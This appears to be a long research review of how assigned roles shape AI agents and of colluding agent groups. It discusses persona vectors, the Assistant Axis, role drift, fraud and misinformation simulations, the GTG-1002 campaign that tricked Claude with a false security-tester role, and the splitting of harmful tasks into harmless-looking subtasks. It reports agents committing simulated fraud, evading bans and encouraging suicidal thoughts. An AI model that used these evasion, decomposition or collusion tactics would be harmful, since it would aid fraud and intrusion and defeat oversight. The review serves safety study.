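A model first learns to predict how texts continue, and many of those texts have people in them. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a research post from Anthropic, gives the example of a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to represent what David wants and what someone like him would do about it. After training on enough stories, speeches and forum arguments, it can continue text as many different characters would.

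Developers then train the model on conversations in which it writes the lines of one character, a helpful AI assistant. Marks and colleagues argue that this later training selects and refines a character without changing how the model works in general. On their account, a system prompt that describes a strict reviewer or a callous planner adds information about who is speaking, and the model writes what that speaker would most plausibly say next.

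A second reason a model keeps to a role is that developers train it to follow instructions, including the operator's instructions in the system prompt. An agent might therefore behave callously because the operator told it to, just as it would write in French if told to.

*PsySafe* has some evidence on how much the description of a bad character and the instruction to act on it each contribute. With the description alone, at least one agent was still dangerous on 85% of harmless tasks, but joint danger, where all the agents behave dangerously in the same round, fell from about 50% to 1.6% or less. With the instruction alone, at least one agent was dangerous on only 3.3% of tasks. So the description was enough to make individual agents behave dangerously, but getting the whole team to do so together also took the instruction.

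An agent that does harm as an obedient assistant may act differently afterward from one that does harm as a malicious character. Marks and colleagues discuss experiments in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and the model then expressed wishes to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. This did not happen when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. The post compares the two cases to praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. These results concern training, so they apply only by analogy to an agent given a harmful prompt. If the analogy holds, an agent told to plant one flaw should be less likely to invent further harm than one told that it is cruel.

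A third reason a model keeps to a role is that each of its replies becomes part of the input for the next one. If a reply opens by agreeing to a request, the most likely continuation carries it out. Marks and colleagues use this to explain attacks that work by forcing a compliant opening. Over a longer conversation, ten callous replies should make an eleventh more likely, because they are evidence that the speaker is callous.

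Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. They contrast two extreme views. In one, the model is a neutral engine that simulates a character and has no aims of its own. In the other, the model does have its own aims, and the character is a mask. An agent that keeps to its role looks the same under both views, so studies of behaviour alone will not show which is closer to the truth.

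### A character as a direction inside the model

While a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can average the activations that accompany a certain trait and look for the direction in which they differ from the rest. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic project, applied this to traits of character. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method needs only a description of the trait in plain words. It compares two groups of responses, one that shows the trait and one that does not, and the persona vector is the difference between their average activations:

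v = mean(activations with the trait) − mean(activations without it).

Adding a multiple of v to the activations while the model writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait.

According to Marks and colleagues, *Persona Vectors* found such directions for "evil", sycophancy and a tendency to make things up, and moving a model along them caused the matching behaviour. System prompts, examples in the conversation and further training all shifted the model along the same directions. The evil vector broke down into more specific concepts, such as psychological manipulation and insults, which activate on ordinary text that illustrates them. This fits the idea that a harmful prompt evokes a kind of character the model already learned from its training text. The reversed morals of *PsySafe*'s agents plausibly worked this way, but this is a guess because nobody examined the agents'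 internals.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the default assistant in the activations of three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They had the models play 275 roles, with 1,200 responses for each, and averaged the activations for every role. The roles differed most along a direction that was nearly the same in all three models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at one end, close to the model's default behaviour, and ghosts, bards and tricksters were at the other. The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average over all the played roles.

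Moving a model along this axis changed how fully it took on a role. The unmodified Qwen had a prompt that called it a debugger, but when a user asked its name, it replied that it was Qwen, a language model. When moved away from the assistant end of the axis, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

Lu and colleagues also tested the axis on harmful roles, using prompts that assign a character likely to go along with a harmful request. Models gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same requests without a character. Pushing the models towards the assistant end of the axis significantly reduced harmful answers. Refusals rose only slightly, because the models usually answered the question in a harmless way. For example, when Llama played an eco-extremist who had to suggest ways to disrupt a business,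 it proposed a boycott instead of sabotage.

A constant push can damage a model's other abilities, so they also developed a gentler method, which they call activation capping. It intervenes only when the activations stray too far from the assistant:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

Here h is the activation, v is the axis (scaled to length one), ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far h lies towards the assistant end, and τ is the lowest value allowed for ⟨h, v⟩. If τ is 2 and ⟨h, v⟩ is 5, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If ⟨h, v⟩ is −1, the minimum is −3, and the formula adds 3v to the activation, which raises ⟨h, v⟩ to 2.

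In Qwen and Llama, capping removed nearly 60% of the harmful answers to these prompts without lowering scores on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. But capping requires access to the model's internals, which an operator who rents a model over the internet does not have.

Capping holds the model near one character, the assistant, so it weakens a harmful role instead of making it steadier. A developer who wants reliable agents could in principle stabilise the assistant without also stabilising a harmful character that an attacker writes into the prompt.

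An angel and a demon lie about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers, so distance alone does not determine harm. To test how the two are related, Lu and colleagues had the models play each role while answering an unrelated question, then asked a harmful one. The further the first answer lay from the assistant, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. When the first answer was close to the assistant end, the second was very rarely harmful. Most likely, leaving the default character makes harmful answers possible, and the particular role determines whether they occur.

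### How roles wear off

Roles are not very stable in long conversations, even though prompts, training and a model's own words all help hold them in place. Lu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Li, Liu and colleagues, which found that models drifted from a character in the system prompt within a few turns. The study traced this drift to the prompt receiving a shrinking share of the model's attention as the conversation grows.

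The largest test of whether an assigned role erodes over a long conversation is *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, play eight fictional characters, among them the vampire Lestat, the murderous computer HAL 9000 and the manager Michael Scott. In each conversation, which ran for more than 100 rounds, the user either interviewed the character about its life and tastes or asked for practical help, such as a recipe or a travel plan. The researchers cut each conversation at ten points and added test questions at each cut to measure the same behaviour early and late.

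The characters faded in both kinds of conversation, and faster when the user wanted practical help. The models went back to how they behave without any role, rather than becoming erratic, both in their scores on a personality questionnaire and in their choice of words. By the last round, the number of word patterns that distinguished a character's answers from the plain model's had fallen by about 41%. Even the longest conversations fitted within the models' limits on input length, so the prompt was never cut off. Larger models kept to their characters better, but their characters faded too.

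As the characters faded, the models also became safer. At the start of a conversation, a model with a character complied with more harmful requests than the same model without one. By the end, it refused nearly as often as the plain model. When a user asked Gemma, playing Lestat, how to kill someone painfully, it started explaining with relish early in the conversation but refused outright after 102 rounds.

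Lu and colleagues saw something similar within a single conversation. They told Qwen to play a broker who helps people trade on inside information, and at first it consistently gave unethical advice. Then the user turned to ordinary questions, such as how a hobby investor should do research. With each explanation, Qwen's activations moved back towards the assistant role. When the user next asked for a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs. Questions about the broker's background moved the activations further from the assistant role.

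In a larger set of simulated conversations, Lu and colleagues found that the user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next answer fell on the axis. They conclude that the latest message matters more than where the model stood before. This weakens the argument that a model's earlier turns lock it into a role. However, the user's messages were replies to the model, so its earlier words may still have influenced its answers indirectly.

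Models can also drift from their default assistant role when nobody has assigned them another. All three models stayed close to it during coding and writing tasks, but drifted away when users confided emotional problems or pressed them about their own consciousness. In one of these conversations, Llama eventually encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. None of the three was a frontier model, and none reasoned at length before answering, so newer systems may drift less or in different ways.

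### A stress test from August 2026

Shouqi, Nazly and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Stress Testing of Role-Playing Language Agents using Multi-Agent Evaluation*, tried to make agents abandon three benign roles: a healthcare assistant that must not diagnose, a customer support agent that must not reveal personal data, and a financial adviser that must not guarantee returns. A second agent questioned each of them for ten turns. In the milder condition, it used a single tactic, trying to override the role. In the harsher condition, it could choose among six tactics, including emotional manipulation, claims of authority and deliberate confusion.

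Consistency scores fell from between 0.83 and 0.86 in the milder condition to between 0.61 and 0.67 in the harsher one. That sounds like a collapse, but the formula makes it less dramatic:

consistency = 1 − contradiction rate − 0.1 × number of tone shifts.

The score cannot go below zero. It fell by about 0.2 for each role, so two extra changes of tone in ten turns would account for the whole fall. Shouqi and colleagues report that unstable tone contributed more than contradiction. Agents moved between formal and sympathetic language when the questioner seemed upset, as a good healthcare assistant might well do.

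Broken rules are more worrying than changes of tone. For the healthcare assistant, the study's measure of them rose from 0.094 in the milder condition to 0.287 in the harsher one. Using the study's formula, that is a rise from about two violations per conversation to nearly six. Some were serious, such as advice to a distressed user that came close to a diagnosis. The automatic scoring relied on keywords, and the list for the healthcare assistant included "you have", which could easily flag an innocent sentence. However, three human experts also scored 60 of the turns. Their scores correlated with the automatic ones at 0.75 to 0.82, and they found slightly more violations.

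The sample is small. Each condition ran three times, which would make 18 conversations for the main comparison, all with Llama 3.3 70B. The healthcare assistant also ran on GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which did somewhat better, but all three models are old by 2026 standards. The study has no condition without pressure, so it cannot show how much the models would have departed from their roles in a friendly conversation. Violations were rare in the first three turns and common after the sixth, but the questioner also used its stronger tactics later, so either the length of the conversation or the severity of the pressure could explain the timing.

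### Which pressures loosen a role, and whether harmful roles are weaker

Most of these findings can be explained if a role competes with the model's default character, the assistant. Practical questions move the model towards the assistant, and so do openly harmful requests, at least in models with effective safety training. Questions about the character's own life move the model away from the assistant and help it stay in the role. Fresh reminders of the role have the same effect, as long as the task looks innocent. Emotional pressure works differently because it can weaken the assistant's own restraints. That may be what happened to the healthcare assistant in the stress test, whose assigned role was already close to the default, although Shouqi and colleagues did not measure its activations.

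The usual roles in an agent team, such as reviewer, evaluator and analyst, are also close to the model's default, near the assistant end of the axis. A reviewer that slips out of its role changes little, so it may go on reviewing much as before. A vicious reviewer starts further from the default and would change more if it slipped, and reviewing is the kind of practical work that gradually weakens an assigned character.

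The fading of roles over a long conversation is only partly reassuring. ChatDev opens a new chat for each phase and restates the agents' roles, which may keep a harmful personality from fading as it would over a conversation of 100 rounds. A role can also do damage without lasting long, since *PsySafe*'s agents were often most dangerous in the first round. A corrupted company mission may not depend on personality at all if the agents simply follow orders, and pressure from other agents can renew a role that would otherwise fade.

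None of these studies directly tested whether a harmful role is as stable as a benign one. Zhang and colleagues had no benign personality for comparison, Shouqi and colleagues had no harmful one, and Luz de Araujo and colleagues included villains but averaged their main results over all eight characters. Indirect evidence suggests that harmful roles are weaker when the task is openly harmful, because safety training then counteracts them in addition to the usual fading of roles. When the task looks innocent, there is little reason to expect a difference. In *PsySafe*, a bad personality in the system prompt showed no sign of fading on harmless tasks, though the test lasted only three rounds.

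A fair test would use pairs of roles that are equally far from the assistant, as the angel and the demon roughly are. The model would do the same ordinary work in each role for 100 rounds, with the same number of reminders, while researchers measured how long it kept to the role.

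## Groups of agents assigned to commit fraud or spread falsehoods

In the experiments described so far, the agents formed one team with one job, and an attacker altered some or all of their roles. Two linked studies instead put a group of agents told to do harm on a simulated social media site, where they were a minority among strangers, and measured how well the group cooperated. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* covers false news and dishonest online trading. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Collude Online*, cover financial fraud. The two research teams overlap, and they released their code as MultiAgent4Collusion and MutiAgent4Fraud [sic].

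Both studies used a simulator that Yang, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *OASIS* (2024). It imitates sites such as X and Reddit and can run up to a million agents. At each step, a recommendation system shows an agent some posts, the agent's language model chooses an action, and the simulator updates the site for everyone.

### A thousand simulated users

*When Autonomy Goes Rogue* used 900 ordinary agents and 100 malicious ones. Nearly all the experiments ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with Llama 3.1 8B as a check. Every agent had an age, a gender and a personality. The malicious agents could post, comment, like, repost and follow, much as the ordinary ones could, and they acted no more often. They could also write plans and read a summary of their group's progress.

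In the misinformation experiments, the researchers measured harm by the likes, reposts and approving comments that ordinary agents gave the malicious agents' posts. In the trading experiments, malicious buyers helped malicious sellers by rating those sellers' goods highly and honest competitors' goods poorly. The researchers measured harm in these experiments by the malicious sellers' sales and profits. They ran each experiment ten times.

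### One false post, with and without a leader

One malicious agent in the study posted that 5G technology spreads the coronavirus. At first, nobody had liked or shared the post.

Under centralised coordination, a leader agent reviews the group's progress and detects that this topic is getting little attention. It then instructs the currently active malicious agents to promote the post, and they like and repost it.

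Under decentralised coordination, nobody gives orders. When a malicious agent recognises a partner's post in its feed, it decides for itself whether to like the post, comment on it, or write something similar.

Either way, an ordinary agent may see a post that already has some support. In one example from the study, the group upvoted a false post and commented that many people believed it, which misled an honest user. If that user reposts the claim, the harm score rises and more ordinary agents see the post.

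Members of decentralised groups still coordinate. They recognise each other's posts and read each other's notes on what has worked, and their instructions mention that they can collaborate, although the paper says at one point that they act independently.

### Whether a leader helps

The groups without a leader consistently did more harm in both the misinformation and the trading experiments. The paper shows this in charts but doesn't give the numbers. It suggests that agents without a leader behaved in more varied ways and explored the site more thoroughly, while agents under a leader all started doing the same things.

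A poor leader could also explain the result. The leader ran on the same small model as its followers, and a stronger model might have managed the group better. The leader also had few agents to command, because on average only about two of the 100 malicious agents were active at each step.

In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) give a reason to doubt that leaderless groups are generally more harmful. They simulated a political influence campaign with ten campaign agents and 40 ordinary ones. In one condition, the campaign agents knew only their goal of promoting a candidate and a hashtag. In another, they also knew who their teammates were. In the most organised condition, they also proposed strategies every five steps, and a separate orchestrator agent merged the proposals into a ranked list for everyone.

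Ordinary agents reshared each campaign post 0.75 times on average in the goal-only condition, 1.02 times when the campaign agents knew their teammates, and 1.19 times with the orchestrator. The chain of posts following a campaign post averaged 3.84, 4.26 and 4.56 posts in the same three conditions. The orchestrated group's posts therefore spread the most, although its lead over the group that knew its teammates was small and each condition ran only three times. The orchestrator compiled the agents' own ideas instead of inventing orders, so it was less directive than the leader in *When Autonomy Goes Rogue*.

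Even the campaign agents that did not know who their teammates were took 82% of their reshares from teammates' posts, although teammates made up only nine of the 49 other accounts. This behavior is close to tacit collusion. The agents could easily find each other because they were all promoting the same hashtag.

The benefit of sharing information is better supported than the benefit of having no leader. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* found that a malicious group did less harm when its members could no longer read each other's notes. Orlando and colleagues found that naming the teammates alone produced most of the gain in coordination.

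*When Autonomy Goes Rogue* varied the number of malicious agents from one to 100 while keeping the number of initial posts fixed. Harm rose with the size of the group, though each extra agent eventually added less. Many agents that acted rarely did more harm than one that acted often, so more activity alone did not explain the increase. The paper's introduction describes a "phase transition", in which a single malicious agent reduced the spread of misinformation and more than ten greatly increased it, but the detailed results show a steady rise with no sign of a threshold.

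### From a public post to a payment

Ren and colleagues used a smaller group of 100 ordinary agents and 10 malicious ones. The ordinary agents ran on Qwen2.5-32B, and they tried 17 models or model settings for the malicious ones. The group started with 140 fraudulent posts, drawn from a set covering 28 types of fraud, including fake investments, romance scams and bogus charities.

The main addition to the simulator was private messaging, which let a malicious agent write to a potential victim or negotiate with its partners. Ordinary agents could also warn each other and send money from simulated bank accounts.

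Ren and colleagues divide a fraud into three stages: attracting a victim's attention, building trust and asking for payment. In one run, a malicious agent advertised a dating coach. When nobody responded, it privately asked a partner to promote the post and offered to promote the partner's next scam in return. The partner then commented on the post, posing as a satisfied customer. Nobody had appointed the first agent as coordinator, so a coordinator can emerge in a group that has no formal leader.

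In another conversation, the malicious agent answered a victim's questions about a course over many messages, then asked for a refundable deposit of $49.99, which the victim paid. In a different one, the agent asked for $30 before it had won the victim's trust, and the victim told it to stop messaging.

The study measures harm in two ways:

- population rate = ordinary agents defrauded / all ordinary agents
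- conversation rate = private conversations that end in fraud / all private conversations between malicious and ordinary agents.

### What a private channel added

To test the effect of collaboration, Ren and colleagues ran the ten malicious agents with and without a private channel for sharing information and planning. All ten used DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. They defrauded 17% of the ordinary agents without the channel and 41% with it. The conversation rate rose from 35.0% to 60.2%.

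The gap of 24 percentage points is probably not noise. It is nearly four standard errors if the ordinary agents are treated as independent, although they are not fully independent because they share a model and a social network. The study reports 11%, 12% and 15% for what appears to be the same baseline with another model, DeepSeek-V3, which suggests results can vary by a few points between runs.

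Both groups had ten agents with the same goal, so the experiment shows that ten agents do more harm when they can plan together in a private channel. It does not compare a group with a single fraudster. It also used only DeepSeek-R1, the model whose agents defrauded the most victims. A private channel may increase harm much less for models that make little use of it.

### Why some groups defrauded more victims

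The table gives results for some of the models, in order of general ability. The ability score ranges from 0 to 1 and combines tests of coding, reasoning, mathematics, knowledge, instruction following and work as an agent.

| Malicious model | Ability score | Population rate (%) | Conversation rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.96 | 6 | 44.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.87 | 17 | 64.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.87 | 5 | 21.1 |
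| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.86 | 41 | 60.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.73 | 11 | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.50 | 2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 4 | 11.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | 2 | 0.0 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that success at fraud correlates strongly with general ability, but across all 17 rows of their data, the correlation between ability and the share of ordinary agents defrauded is only a little above 0.5. Ability therefore accounts for less than a third of the variation. The most able model, o4-mini, defrauded few victims. The weakest models defrauded 2% to 4% of ordinary agents without a single successful private conversation, presumably because some victims responded to public posts, so GPT-4o's 4% is no higher than what groups achieved without private persuasion.

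DeepSeek-R1 led mostly because it reached more victims. It was slightly less persuasive in private than Claude 3.7 Sonnet but defrauded more than twice as many agents. Its agents apparently had private contact with 75% of the ordinary agents, and 41% dealt with at least two fraudsters, compared with 16% and 6% for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-R1's agents also made far more public comments than GPT-4o's (1,548 compared with 193), and new comments made the recommendation system show their posts again.

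Posting often was not enough for fraud to succeed. Agents running on Qwen2.5-72B wrote more posts than those running on DeepSeek-R1 but defrauded only 2% of the ordinary agents. Many groups carried out their plans poorly. Another language model reviewed a small sample of cases and judged that agents needlessly repeated finished steps in 87% of the Qwen2.5-72B cases and 70% of the GPT-4o cases, but only 9% of the DeepSeek-R1 cases.

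The victims' model mattered at least as much. When DeepSeek-V3 played the fraudsters, the population rate was 11% against Qwen2.5-32B, 4% against the larger Qwen2.5-72B, and 1% against DeepSeek-V3 itself.

Ren and colleagues' finding that longer conversations make victims more vulnerable is less informative than it seems. DeepSeek-R1's success rate rose from 10.8% at five rounds to 60.2% at 40, but the last figure equals the model's overall conversation-level success rate, so the numbers appear to be running totals, which cannot fall as rounds are added.

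In the same study, the fraud rate fell when malicious agents made up a smaller share of the population, but the number of victims did not always fall with it. With ten fraudsters, the share of ordinary agents defrauded was 12% among 100 ordinary agents (12 victims), 7.5% among 200 (15 victims) and 1.4% among 500 (seven victims).

### How rarely models refused

Llama 3.1 405B often chose to do nothing, but the other models almost never refused to commit fraud. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most conservative of them, refused only 0.3% of the time. The aim, stated openly in the instructions, was to get as many people as possible to send money.

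Ren and colleagues argue that safety training focuses on isolated questions and answers and does not carry over to agents that act over many steps. This is plausible because each step of a fraud can be as small as liking a post or answering a message. Alternatively, the models may have recognised the site as a simulation and treated the fraud as a game, a possibility the study did not test.

The measure of refusal is also narrow, because it counts only cases in which an agent did nothing or tried an action that was not permitted. An agent that posted harmless remarks would count as compliant, so the measure cannot distinguish reluctance from lack of skill in the models that defrauded almost no one.

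All of these models are now old. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, tested newer ones, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The first version of their report covered seven kinds of risk, including collusion, but the 2026 version updated only five, which did not include collusion.

### Labels, bans and warnings from other users

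*When Autonomy Goes Rogue* compared three ways of limiting a malicious group: advising ordinary agents in advance to think critically, putting warnings on all malicious posts halfway through a run, and using GPT-4 to find and ban malicious agents every ten steps. The warnings worked best and the advice worked least well.

The labels probably work less well than these results suggest. They were perfectly accurate, which no real platform could manage. They also advised users not to like, share or comment on the post, and the study measured harm by counting likes, reposts and comments. The ordinary agents are language models trained to follow instructions, so they may have obeyed the labels without becoming more sceptical of the claims.

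The GPT-4 detector's reported accuracy fell from 94.7% to 91.3% over successive checks. Ordinary agents made up 90% of the initial population, so even a detector that never flagged anyone would have started at 90%.

After the labels appeared, the malicious groups wrote more new posts and chose their words more carefully. After bans, the remaining agents behaved more like ordinary users, and the detector caught a smaller share of them. The researchers had instructed the agents to review what worked and, after a ban, to avoid the behaviour that had got their partners caught, so the agents worked out only the details of evasion themselves. The paper nonetheless presents such changes as something agents can develop on their own.

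Ren and colleagues tested similar measures against fraud. Warnings on posts and in private chats lowered DeepSeek-V3's population rate from 15% to 10%. The effect may be very small, since other tables in the study list the starting rate as 11% or 12%. The conversation rate rose from 45.8% to 50.0%, which they interpret as a dangerous sign that the agents adapted to the warnings. But 11 successes in 24 conversations would give 45.8%, and one more would give 50%. If the samples were that small, the rise is not evidence of adaptation.

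Banning agents worked much better. A monitor running on DeepSeek-V3 read the agents' public activity and removed suspicious accounts. This lowered the population rate from 15% to 3% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 10% to 2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning. The monitor banned no ordinary agents, though it missed about a quarter of the malicious agents running on DeepSeek-V3. In a separate test, the malicious agents learned about each banned partner and could adjust their behaviour. The share that the monitor caught fell from roughly 90% to about 75%, still without any false bans.

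Warnings between agents worked about as well as bans. When the researchers told all the ordinary agents to warn others about fraud, DeepSeek-V3's population rate fell to 2%. The effect was nearly as large when only half of them had this instruction. A few ordinary agents also reported scammers or posted alerts without being told to, but the researchers did not count how often. Real users would be harder to recruit because they can't be instructed through a prompt.

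### Simulated victims and an assigned aim

Language models also play the ordinary people in these simulations. In the main experiments, all the ordinary agents in a run use the same model with different personality descriptions, so a trick that fools one is likely to fool many others. The list of possible actions may also make fraud easier. In the fraud study, an ordinary agent's 13 options always include sending money, clicking a link and handing over personal information, which is not how most people use social media.

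Researchers who study such simulations have similar doubts. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) describes a "validation crisis", in which many studies check only whether the agents' behaviour looks plausible. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), a critical review, found that the worst form of validation was asking a language model to rate its own believability. It also notes that models write longer and more polite messages than people do.

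*Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) reports that the effects of repeating a claim to simulated users depend on which model plays them. This matters because malicious groups rely heavily on repetition. *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks* (Münker, Schwager and Rettinger, 2025) recommends testing how closely simulated users match real behaviour in the setting used to fit the simulation. Neither of the two studies of malicious groups reports such a test.

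The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how many people a group of agents could defraud. The comparisons are more reliable because both sides faced the same kind of victim. DeepSeek-R1's agents probably benefited from planning together, even if real people would have been much harder or easier to fool. The results may apply more directly to fraud against AI agents that handle messages and payments for their users, since those victims would also be language models.

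The agents in both studies were also given their malicious aim. Ren and colleagues describe their agents' collaboration as spontaneous, but the agents were told that they belonged to a malicious group and how many partners they had. The agents chose their own tactics and sometimes their own division of labour. Neither study included agents that had the same partners and channels but no instruction to do harm, so neither shows that agents would choose such an aim on their own. Better evidence on that question comes from agents that have a chance to collude but no such instruction, and from agents that build their own channels, as in the Hugging Face attack.

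## An espionage campaign by agents told they were security testers

Ren and colleagues gave their fraud agents instructions that openly named a harmful aim, but in the best-known real case of criminals using a team of agents, the instructions described honest work. In September 2025, hackers used many copies of Claude, Anthropic's language model, to attack companies and government agencies, telling the model that the work was a security test. Anthropic labelled the hackers GTG-1002 and assessed with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored them. Nearly everything publicly known about the campaign comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) and later statements by the company's staff.

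### What the agents did and what people did

Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September, within two weeks of the first offensive activity it could confirm, according to Logan Graham, who leads the company's Frontier Red Team. His testimony appears in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). In the ten days after detecting the operation, Anthropic banned the accounts it identified, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It made the campaign public on 13 November. On 26 November, the committee's Republican leaders asked the company to testify. Their request, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), called the operation "partially autonomous". Graham testified on 17 December.

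The hackers went after roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They got into only a handful.

People chose the targets and built the software framework that ran the campaign. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, then did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. A human operator had to approve the move from exploring a target to attacking it, the use of stolen login details, and the final choice of data to take. Anthropic's blog post of the same title (2025) reports perhaps four to six such decisions per campaign. Graham estimated that one operator using this arrangement did the work of a ten-person team.

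Anthropic describes the 80% to 90% figure in one place as a share of tactical work and in another as a share of the campaign's tasks, and it doesn't explain how it counted either. The figure also seems to leave out the work of building the framework. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said building it was the hardest part and took a lot of human labour. The blog post also overstated the attack's speed at first, reporting thousands of requests per second. Anthropic corrected this a day later to thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second.

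### A false role that fitted the job

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with attacks, so the hackers had to deceive it. According to the full report, they claimed to work for legitimate security firms and convinced Claude that it was helping with defensive testing. According to the blog post, they told Claude that it was an employee of such a firm. In both accounts, the hackers gave the agents the role of security tester.

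Security testers attack their clients' systems with the clients' permission, and legitimate defenders also use many of the tools in this campaign. Permission is the main difference between a tester and an intruder, and it depends on facts outside the conversation. An agent that has only the operator's word that permission was given can work carefully and honestly and still help an intruder.

A false benign role therefore differs from the villainous personalities in *PsySafe*, which conflicted with the model's default character. A diligent security tester is presumably close to the evaluators and reviewers that Lu and colleagues found near the default, though nobody has measured this for GTG-1002's agents. If so, the model will probably stay in the role, and keeping it closer to its default character would do little to prevent the harm. These agents also differed from agents that identify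 an action as out of bounds and take it anyway.

The second feature was that the framework split each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate Claude agents. Anthropic reports that each task looked legitimate on its own, and that the agents carried them out without seeing the wider malicious context. Graham added that the hackers spread the work over many accounts and used separate copies of the model for different parts of the attacks on different targets.

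The report is unclear about what held the whole plan. It describes Claude as the system that broke the attacks into tasks, but also describes separate software that tracked progress and combined the results. If a copy of Claude divided up the attacks, it saw much more of the plan than the agents below it, so its compliance must have come mostly from the false role. Some of the tasks also fit that role badly. For example, Claude sorted stolen material by its intelligence value, which a hired tester would have little reason to do.

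Monitoring exposed the campaign, rather than a refusal by the agents. Anthropic says the sustained activity set off one of its monitoring systems, which led to a human investigation. This makes sense because a monitor that covers many requests over many days has evidence that no single agent had.

These agents probably colluded under Rose and colleagues' definition, which does not depend on intention. The definition in *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* fits the hackers much better than their agents.

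### Combining models that are safe alone

The idea of dividing a harmful task among models is older than the campaign. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) argued that testing models one at a time misses this kind of misuse. They imagine an attacker with a set of models M and a test r, where r(o) = 1 if the output o is what the attacker wants. At each turn, the attacker looks at everything produced so far, picks a model m from M and a prompt x, and receives o = m(x). The attacker wins if some output passes the test within N turns. An attacker may win with two models even if they would always lose with either one alone.

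Their experiments paired a capable model that refused harmful requests with a weaker one that mostly complied. The capable model did the hard but harmless part of each task, and the weaker model did the easy but harmful part. The largest test used 300 variations of one task, writing a working program with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone and Llama 2 70B succeeded 2.0% of the time, but together they succeeded 42.7% of the time. Dividing the task achieved almost nothing without combining the models, because when each model did both parts itself, Opus still never succeeded and Llama succeeded only 3.3% of the time.

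That pair gained the most, and others gained much less. Mixtral 8x7B, for example, went from 25.3% alone to 31.3% with Opus. GPT-4 judged all the programs, and every model in the study is now obsolete.

In this design, one model always handles an openly harmful part. GTG-1002 reportedly had no such part and used only copies of a single model. Jones and colleagues cite a closer precedent, a 2023 paper in which Glukhov and colleagues argued that some harmful tasks consist entirely of harmless subtasks that one cautious model will solve. But Anthropic could see only how the hackers used Claude. They may have given the most openly harmful parts to another model, in which case the campaign would look more like the 2024 experiment.

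In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested the all-harmless version on current agents. They wrote 253 harmful tasks, such as tampering with invoices and falsifying audit records, for a simulated workplace with a database, a code repository and a file store. Each agent got every task both as a single request and as a series of about six subtasks, with its memory cleared after each subtask. Only the changes the agent had made to the workplace carried over.

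Six of the seven agents (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GLM-5.3) behaved alike. The seventh was a small open model. The figures are percentages of tasks, and a task split into parts counts as refused if the agent declined any part.

| Agents | Refused whole | Refused divided | Completed whole | Completed divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six agents | 88.3–96.4 | 5.5–16.6 | at most 2.8 | 42.7–68.3 |
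| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8 | 1.8 | 15.7 | 32.0 |

The few remaining refusals may be partly due to imperfect division of the tasks. Three separate safety filters, shown the subtasks one at a time, labelled about 97% of them harmless. If the other 3% were spread randomly across tasks, a task with six parts would contain at least one suspicious part about 17% of the time (1 − 0.97⁶), which is close to the highest refusal rate in the table. Agents may therefore refuse almost nothing when every subtask looks harmless.

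The drop in refusals is better evidence that the agents failed to recognise the harm than the rise in completed tasks, because smaller steps are also easier to complete. Of the tasks it didn't refuse, Qwen completed 21% when they were whole and 33% when they were divided. Easier steps probably also explain some of the increase for the other agents.

The attacker still needed capable agents. A weak model with its refusals removed completed none of the whole tasks. Among the capable agents, the newest, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, completed fewer divided tasks than GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 respectively. After reading the agents' records, Kothamasu and colleagues attributed this to overthinking. Safety refusals accounted for at most 32.1% of any agent's failures on divided tasks.

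One proposed defence checks a user's recent requests together. Kothamasu and colleagues object that an attacker can spread the requests over several accounts or models. GTG-1002 spread its work over many accounts, and Anthropic still caught it, but only after intrusions had succeeded.

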